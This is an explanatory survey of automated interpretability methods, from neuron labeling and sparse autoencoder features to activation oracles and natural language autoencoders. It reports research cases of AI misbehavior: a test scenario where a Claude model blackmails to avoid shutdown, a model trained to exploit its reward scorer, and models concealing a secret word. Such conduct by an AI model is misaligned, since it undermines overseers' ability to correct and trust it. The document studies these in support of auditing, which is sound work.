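To look for the debt-to-income ratio inside a loan model, a researcher has to know which parts of the network respond to debts or income. The parts have no names, and there are too many to study by hand. Even GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 300,000 neurons. Since 2023, researchers have used other language models to write a short description, or label, for each part.

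A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's MLPs. For every token, it computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Most labels describe the texts that make the activation large, but a label can instead describe how the vector affects the model's output.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 receives the texts that activate a neuron most, with the activation next to every token, and writes a short description. In a second step, called simulation, a model is given only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

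Take the text "The rent is overdue again" and a neuron whose activations run from 0 to 10. Suppose there are two candidate descriptions, "late payments" and "housing":

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "late payments" | Predicted from "housing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rent | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| overdue | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| again | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the score is

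$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

The real activations average 2 and the "late payments" predictions average 3, which gives a correlation of $50/\sqrt{48 \cdot 56} \approx 0.96$. The "housing" predictions give $6/\sqrt{48 \cdot 62} \approx 0.11$. The correlation depends on whether the predictions peak on the right tokens. It does not depend on their scale, so predictions twice as large would score the same.

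The team labeled all 307,200 neurons this way. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, though it called most of the neurons they described "not very interesting". It also reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the descriptions raised the scores.

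### What a high score can hide

A good score was weak evidence that a description was right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They put words that fitted each description into sentences, and they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the fitting words activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the passages that did. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia that named no day.

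The score could miss errors in a label because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", and five random passages will hardly ever contain "2001", so the label will usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

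Among the 300 neurons, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate. This is only limited evidence against the scores, because they all fell between 0.8 and 1 and so varied too little to show much of a correlation. The error rates, which concern the best-scoring 0.6% of the labels, are the stronger finding.

### Moving to sparse autoencoder features

Some neurons have no good short description. A 2023 Anthropic article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A single label for such a neuron is either very vague or wrong about most of its activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) finds the same fault in methods that give each neuron only one description. To avoid this problem, researchers applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features, which tend to represent one concept each.

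A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so the cost of labeling them became a problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open labeling pipeline built by the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. The lab estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The software runs the network on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B then gets 40 short excerpts with the activating words marked and writes a label.

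To make scoring cheaper, they replaced simulation with simpler questions. In detection, a model reads the label and decides whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they are the right ones. Embedding scoring only measures how similar the label and the excerpt are, using a small model that turns texts into vectors. The team also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted various excerpts, and compared those ratings with the scores:

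| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

So fuzzing agreed with people at least as well as simulation did, at a fraction of the price.

The labels were decent but far from exact. On a set of more than 500 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, the median detection score was about 0.75, and a quarter of the labels scored about 0.65 or less. A label taken at random from another feature scored 0.51, close to guessing. Labels for features still scored well above labels for neurons, even when the researchers counted only each token's most active neurons.

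A control with a randomly initialized autoencoder scored 0.54, so the labels reflect something learned in training. Such controls matter because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns.

The choice of excerpts changes the label. The model described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also activated on "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature about food, the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest activations scored 0.89.

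The same label can also score well on one test and poorly on another. One label described verbs that connect a subject to more information about it, often in formal or descriptive prose. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" was easy to recognize, and 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains a verb of that kind. Even detection is a fairly easy test, since most of the non-activating excerpts are about something unrelated. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a significant fraction of labels were not specific enough to distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

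### Writing the label from the feature's direction

All of these methods need a large collection of text for every new autoencoder. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model the feature's direction, which is the vector that the autoencoder's decoder adds when the feature is active, and uses no texts.

The prompt is the same for every feature and asks for an explanation. At one layer, the software adds the direction to the activations of a few prompt tokens, much as in steering:

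$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v .$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a label such as "forever". Untrained models are nearly useless at this, so Meng and colleagues trained the layers after the injection point on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. They froze the earlier layers so that the direction kept its meaning. A language model had first removed labels that were vague or didn't fit the feature's example texts.

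To test the result, another language model judged whether the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for features left out of training. On the features with the most reliable labels, agreement was 1.2% before training, 41.3% after 1,500 examples and 56.1% after 48,000. Size and layer mattered a great deal. With 12,000 training examples each, the results were:

| Model | Agreement, earliest layer tested | Agreement, latest layer tested |
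|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 20.2% |

The drop may occur because a direction injected at a late layer leaves the model fewer layers to turn it into words. Each row and column also involves a different autoencoder, so some of the variation may come from differences in the features.

The skill transferred without further training to a second autoencoder on the same layer, with 65.9% agreement. The 27B model could also label features from smaller models, using a simple linear map between its activations and theirs. It reached 32.1% agreement on the 4B model's features, compared with 39.4% for a 4B model trained on its own.

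Meng and colleagues argue that labels based on example texts are superficial, because they describe what the texts have in common and not what the feature represents. Their evidence only partly supports the idea that the new labels go deeper. They trained the model on labels that came from example texts and scored it on agreement with such labels, so it could reproduce their errors and still score well. Some individual cases are more encouraging. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature always activated most strongly on the word "forever", which is the label the trained model gave. When the researchers injected a feature for love and one for coffee together, the model wrote "love of coffee", a combination that may not have appeared in any single training label. These are selected examples, though, and nobody checked systematically whether the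 labels were correct.

### The neuron that adds "John"

A label based on activating texts may also describe what activates a component without describing what the component does. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start, with the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The label "periods" would fit whether the neuron prepares the model to capitalize the next word or counts sentences.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a research fellowship program at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to what the model is about to write. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 does this both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the Gospel of John. It looks like a neuron with two unrelated meanings if only its inputs are considered.

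The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. It comes from a database in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, for which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe every neuron in that Llama model. By automated measures, their descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. But leaving out "John" doesn't lower a description's score on those measures if it predicts the neuron's activations well.

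One neuron doesn't show how often this happens, but Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in general look simpler from the output side. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

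Sparse autoencoder features and closely related kinds of features have the same problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that activate when a model has to name the color of grass in one word. Both activate on similar texts about green, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. The second feature feeds into later features for writing color codes. When the model had to give the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

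### Scoring a label by its effect

One way to test a label is to change the component and see whether the label predicts what happens. Bills and colleagues had already experimented with switching neurons off. Huang and colleagues tested, for example, whether neurons with labels about years affected a model's answer to "The year after 2023 is". They used activation patching, replacing a neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect across their tests, although changing one neuron would also have little effect if the concept were spread over many.

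Paulo and colleagues turned the idea into a score for features. They have the network write text with the feature turned up and again without the change, and ask how much more probable the label $z$ becomes for a language model that has read the altered text:

$$S = \text{average of } \bigl[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\bigr].$$

If reading the altered text raises the probability of the label "words about reputation" from 1% to 4%, that pair of texts contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. The researchers compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any network repeat one obvious word. The reputation label comes from a real feature, which made the model write words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it. Features that scored poorly on fuzzing tended to score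 slightly better on this test, so some features that look unexplainable may only need a label for their effects.

Another option is to include a feature's connections in the evidence. Anthropic's team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the group's features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

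| Evidence about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, Claude did barely better than chance. There were only ten groups, all deliberately hard, but auditors face this kind of choice. In a test scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, the same team tried several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Turning up one of them led the model to blackmail, and turning up the others had no effect.

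For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then wrote descriptions, which were tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Another test switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could repair. Unlike a correlation alone, this score depends on the model's output. But the description is only used to predict the activation, and the neuron's own vector still determines what that activation adds to the network, so a description of the "John" neuron could pass this test without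 mentioning John.

### From labels to a decision

If every label in the loan model were correct on both sides, a researcher could list the features active during one refusal, which might include "debt", "income" and "religious affiliation". The religion feature would probably activate on any application that mentioned religion, whether or not the mention affected the decision. The list would therefore look much the same whether the applicant was refused because of religion or because of debt.

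Such a list would also be long. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same increase in error in 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Activation verbalizers avoid the list by describing the whole activation in a sentence, but that doesn't establish which of the contents mattered.

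To find out whether religion mattered, the researcher has to suppress that feature and run the application again. If the model still refuses it, religion may have played a part anyway, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. If the model approves it instead, the test doesn't show how religion led to the original refusal. Religion may have counted against the applicant directly, or it may have made the model treat the same debts as more serious. To tell which happened, the researcher has to follow the connections between the features for that one application.

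## How are activations translated into sentences?

It is slow to trace the connections between features for every refused loan, and the features' labels may be wrong. Since 2024, researchers have developed a more direct approach, in which a language model receives an activation and describes what it contains. For a refused applicant, they could give the language model the activation from just before the decision and might get back "the applicant's debts are high for their income". Methods of this kind differ mainly in how the language model learns to read activations and how its descriptions are judged during training.

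### Asking an untrained model

The earliest versions involve no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses activation patching to insert an activation from one text into a second prompt, such as "The largest city in x", in place of the activation at "x". The model then continues the text. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. If it lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in "x", the model describes whatever "x" now stands for.

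They applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The description depended on the layer that the activation came from:

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 4 | A title for queens and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates |

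The activation at the end of the name gradually came to include information from the earlier words. But it may not have contained Diana's dates, because the layers after the patch can add facts that the model knows, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Their method guarantees only that the activation is the description's sole source of information about the original text. If a description of the loan model's activation mentions religion, that information either came from the activation or was a guess.

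Patching was significantly more accurate on 6 of 12 kinds of facts than probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from an activation. For the names of companies' CEOs, patching scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. However, the comparison gave patching an advantage, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared after patching into any one of the layers, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points for training and testing a probe.

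Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their prompt presents the activation as a message from the user and starts the model's reply with a promise to summarize it. They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. A description might read "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation stood only for Mount Everest. They therefore score each token $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability:

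$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}, h) - p(t_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

If "Mount" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.69, so the word depends on the activation. If "tourist" has a probability of 0.62 with the activation and 0.60 without it, its score is only 0.02, because the preceding words already make it likely.

Models that haven't been trained for this task are unreliable at it because they have never had to process an activation from a middle layer at the position of an ordinary word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) also cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation.

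### Training a decoder to answer questions

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first released in 2024) trained a copy of the model, called the decoder, to answer questions about activations it is given. Nobody has a written record of what an activation contains, so Pan and colleagues created activations with known contents. They put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" in front of an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and saved the model's activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, along with questions and answers about them. For the pirate instruction, one question was "What is the model's goal?" and the answer was "To sail the Seven Seas." The full set has 16,732 examples about goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

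In some examples, the decoder did not receive the activations of the instruction itself, because it could have learned to read the word "pirate" directly from them. Attention still carries traces of the instruction into the activations of the question about the sky.

Training made a large difference. Given the activation of a country's name, the decoder named the country's currency correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for *Patchscopes* on the same model. In another test, a model had a hidden instruction to play a famous scientist. Using only activations from the user's messages, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did using the whole conversation.

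The training answers still limit what a decoder can learn. They describe the instruction given to the model, and Pan and colleagues assume that the activation reflects it, so the *LatentQA* abstract calls the answers "pseudo-labels". If the model ignored the instruction, the answer is wrong. Researchers also need to know the content in advance. For example, they could instruct a loan model to distrust applicants who mention religion and train a decoder on the resulting activations. But a model that picked up this bias during training has no such instruction in its prompt, and the bias may look different in its activations, so the decoder would have to generalize from instructed bias to learned bias.

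Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalization with more varied training. They call a decoder that can answer arbitrary questions about activations an activation oracle, and they trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Example question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction, from the *LatentQA* data |
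| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in existing datasets |
| Missing text | What were the previous ten tokens? | The text itself |

The missing-text task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. To insert an activation into the oracle, it is scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, then added there. Meng and colleagues injected a feature's direction in much the same way.

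Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. So it can find some information that is absent from the text. But it was not trained to express uncertainty, and it often answers when it has little evidence.

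*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training method by using better conversational data and activations from several layers. It argues that the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this with a bottleneck similar to the ones in concept bottleneck models. An encoder compares each token's activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps only the 16 that are most active. It then turns those back into a vector for the decoder:

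$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

The decoder receives $a'$ and a question, but never the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues first trained both parts on web text. The encoder read the activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its users.

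A reader can check the decoder's answer against the active concepts. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's answer was legal liability. Concepts labeled as about liability were active, which suggests that liability was represented in the model, though not that it caused the refusal.

The concepts get their names from the automatic labeling described earlier, and some are hard to interpret. In one example, the question was whether the model assumed a user was male, and two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder is still a language model, so a reader can see which concepts it received but not how it combined them.

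### Natural language autoencoders

All these decoders learn at least partly from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method whose main training stage needs no such questions. One model is trained to describe an activation in English, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Because the description is already in English, nobody has to label it afterward, as they would the features of a sparse autoencoder.

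A natural language autoencoder (NLA) involves three copies of the same language model:

- **The target model** is the one under study. It stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
- **The activation verbalizer** receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, which asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages.
- **The activation reconstructor** reads the description, without access to the original text or activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. A learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

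If $h$ is an activation, $z$ the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 .$$

To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

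Real activations have thousands of entries, but two made-up activations with two entries each are enough to show the calculation. Their average is (0.8, 0.4).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean | | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The FVE is $1 - 0.06/0.20 = 0.70$. It would be 1 for perfect reconstructions and 0 if the descriptions were no more useful than the average vector. The calculation compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

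### How the two models learn

Training can't simply start from two copies of the target model, because the verbalizer would never have received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and would write nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, for which they cut off texts at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and summarizes the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a text that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", the summary included the need to complete the name of the Korean dynasty Joseon. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives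 an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude Opus 4.5 never receives the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses about what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

After the warm start, the two models train together without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It reads a description, and training adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the original activation.

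Training the verbalizer requires reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words, and the error can't be passed back through them as it can through numerical calculations. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. If one description gives an error of 0.02 and another 0.10, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

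A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart. With $V$ for the current verbalizer, $V_0$ for the warm-started one and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the verbalizer learns to maximize roughly

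$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V \,\|\, V_0).$$

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the error. By the end of training, their NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the training does not require

The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, like the rationale writer and classifier that used "The" and "This" to signal a postcode. They could also use a fluent but false sentence, such as "the applicant is a retired sailor", to stand for high debts. If both models used it consistently, the error could be as low as with an accurate description. The warm start and the penalty favor ordinary English, but neither checks whether a sentence is true.

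There is still some reason to expect useful descriptions. Training starts from summaries mostly about the text, and an accurate description is one efficient way to pass on what an activation contains. The verbalizer is also limited to fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't copy a long input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing got steadily worse during training, and the descriptions contain many false details.

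Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to answer a math problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method of solving it. Another tested whether descriptions revealed when a book was written. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 rounds and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may have displaced those that help an auditor.

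### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on one such conversation, in which the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for someone whose first language was Russian. Russian was mentioned even in descriptions of activations from before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

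They then searched the descriptions of five such conversations for the names of languages. In each one, the language of the coming reply appeared long before the model switched to it, while other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the verbalizer probably wasn't naming languages at random.

The pattern suggested that someone may have translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Such data would have taught the model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

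The data are good evidence for this explanation because they exist independently of what the verbalizer wrote. The evidence that the model believed something about the user is weaker. The verbalizer has learned to write plausible accounts of what a model is thinking, so it might have written a similar description for an activation that only encoded "the reply will be in Russian". Whether the model held a belief about the user hardly mattered for finding the faulty data.

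The case also shows why a method that doesn't rely on questions can be useful. To get the same result from an activation oracle, someone would have had to think to ask about the user's native language. A question that mentioned Russian could also have prompted the oracle to guess "yes".

### Cost and the restriction to one layer

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on a newer type of processor to train an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 400-token loan application would take about 200,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than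 about 10,000 tokens, and they have to choose which parts of long conversations to examine.

Auditors can do less training by reusing an NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little of its FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs trained on four models also worked on copies of those models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The NLAs' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

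The original NLAs read one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so they can miss information elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this motive, but an NLA for a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

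Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, though the reconstructor had to rebuild only one of them. This made the NLA better at finding secret words that were easier to read in early layers. To reduce computation, they also averaged activations over up to 256 tokens, so one description could cover a longer passage. Averaging helped reveal that a model had made up facts, as long as the window was no longer than the made-up passage, because the signs were spread throughout that passage. But it made secret words harder to find, since these showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply. Averaging could likewise hide the trace of a single sentence about religion in a loan application.

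## How much of what these translations say is true?

A description of the loan model's activation might read "application to a credit union in Ohio; the applicant's faith makes the file look risky." Anyone can check the credit union against the application, but the remark about faith concerns the model's own processing and can't be checked against any document. Most measurements of error therefore cover statements about the text, because only those have known correct answers.

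### Errors that the original text exposes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each of the NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compared them with the document. Claims about general themes were accurate more often than claims about specific details, though Haiku made some mistakes in checking them. For a passage about Korean royal history, the NLA correctly identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage does not mention. Most false claims were like this one, related to the text rather than wholly invented.

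*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an evaluation in which nearly every NLA description contained something that the surrounding context contradicted. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from their NLA for Qwen3-8B. The source text announces a Korean language program's event, with Cornell gift cards for the winner, but the description places the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago.

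Repetition helps to sort good claims from bad. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that came up at several tokens were more likely to be true. They also tried using the reconstructor as a fact-checker. If $z$ is a description, $z_{-c}$ the same description without claim $c$, and $R$ the reconstructor, then the claim's contribution to rebuilding the activation $h$ is

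$$\|h - R(z_{-c})\|^2 - \|h - R(z)\|^2 .$$

On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one. But the differences were too noisy to show which claims in a single description were true.

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, though it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction more. Bazzani and Mossing therefore rewarded accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the preceding text, and checked the description's predictions against four continuations that the model had written. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to other abilities. When they applied the reward from the start, the NLA learned to avoid errors by making weaker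 claims. For the Korean event, it now wrote of a "likely university setting."

Opus can't check claims about the model's inner state, so it gives them no credit or penalty, even though these are the claims auditors would most like the reward to cover. An NLA trained this way might be right about the credit union but still as unreliable as before about the applicant's faith.

### Picking out a state and saying what it does

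Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't close this gap even in principle, because a text can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly describing what that activation does in the network.

In one example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone. Someone could then replace the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. In the loan case, "religious affiliation, counted against the applicant" and "religious affiliation, noted and set aside" might score almost equally well, even though they are opposite answers to the applicant's question.

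Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment the same way. In their view, a false claim about a related chronicle helps reconstruction because it is close to the right topic, and true claims help more because they are usually even closer. Every claim in the experiment was about the input text, so the experiment gives no evidence about claims that assign a role to a state.

Denamganaï proves a related point. Take a verbalizer $V$ and its reconstructor $R$, and let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps texts one for one, for example by exchanging "debt" and "religion" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

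$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V .$$

The reconstructions are exactly the same as before, and so are their scores, but a loan officer reading the descriptions would be misled about every file. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

The proof shows what could happen, but training may still tend to produce honest English. Anthropic's tests found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing or translating the descriptions lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. FVE fell more when rewrites removed contradictory claims or cut a description to two or three sentences, which also removes information. Denamganaï tested for a private code by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different model family. For Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, this reconstructor did no worse than the one trained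 with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B's, the one trained with the verbalizer did better on some tests, so that pair seems to have developed some conventions of its own.

An NLA can also score well with bad descriptions that aren't a code. Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from implausible descriptions and then trained it for reconstruction as usual. This training did little to make the descriptions more plausible. Only 0.7% of the NLA's claims counted as plausible, compared with 7.6% for a standard NLA, yet its FVE was 0.68, close to the standard NLA's 0.70.

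### Editing the description to change the answer

The best available reply to Šekrst and Geld is to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, ending in "had to grab it," and Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit." The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

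The researchers rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse," "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese." The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them gave a direction for steering:

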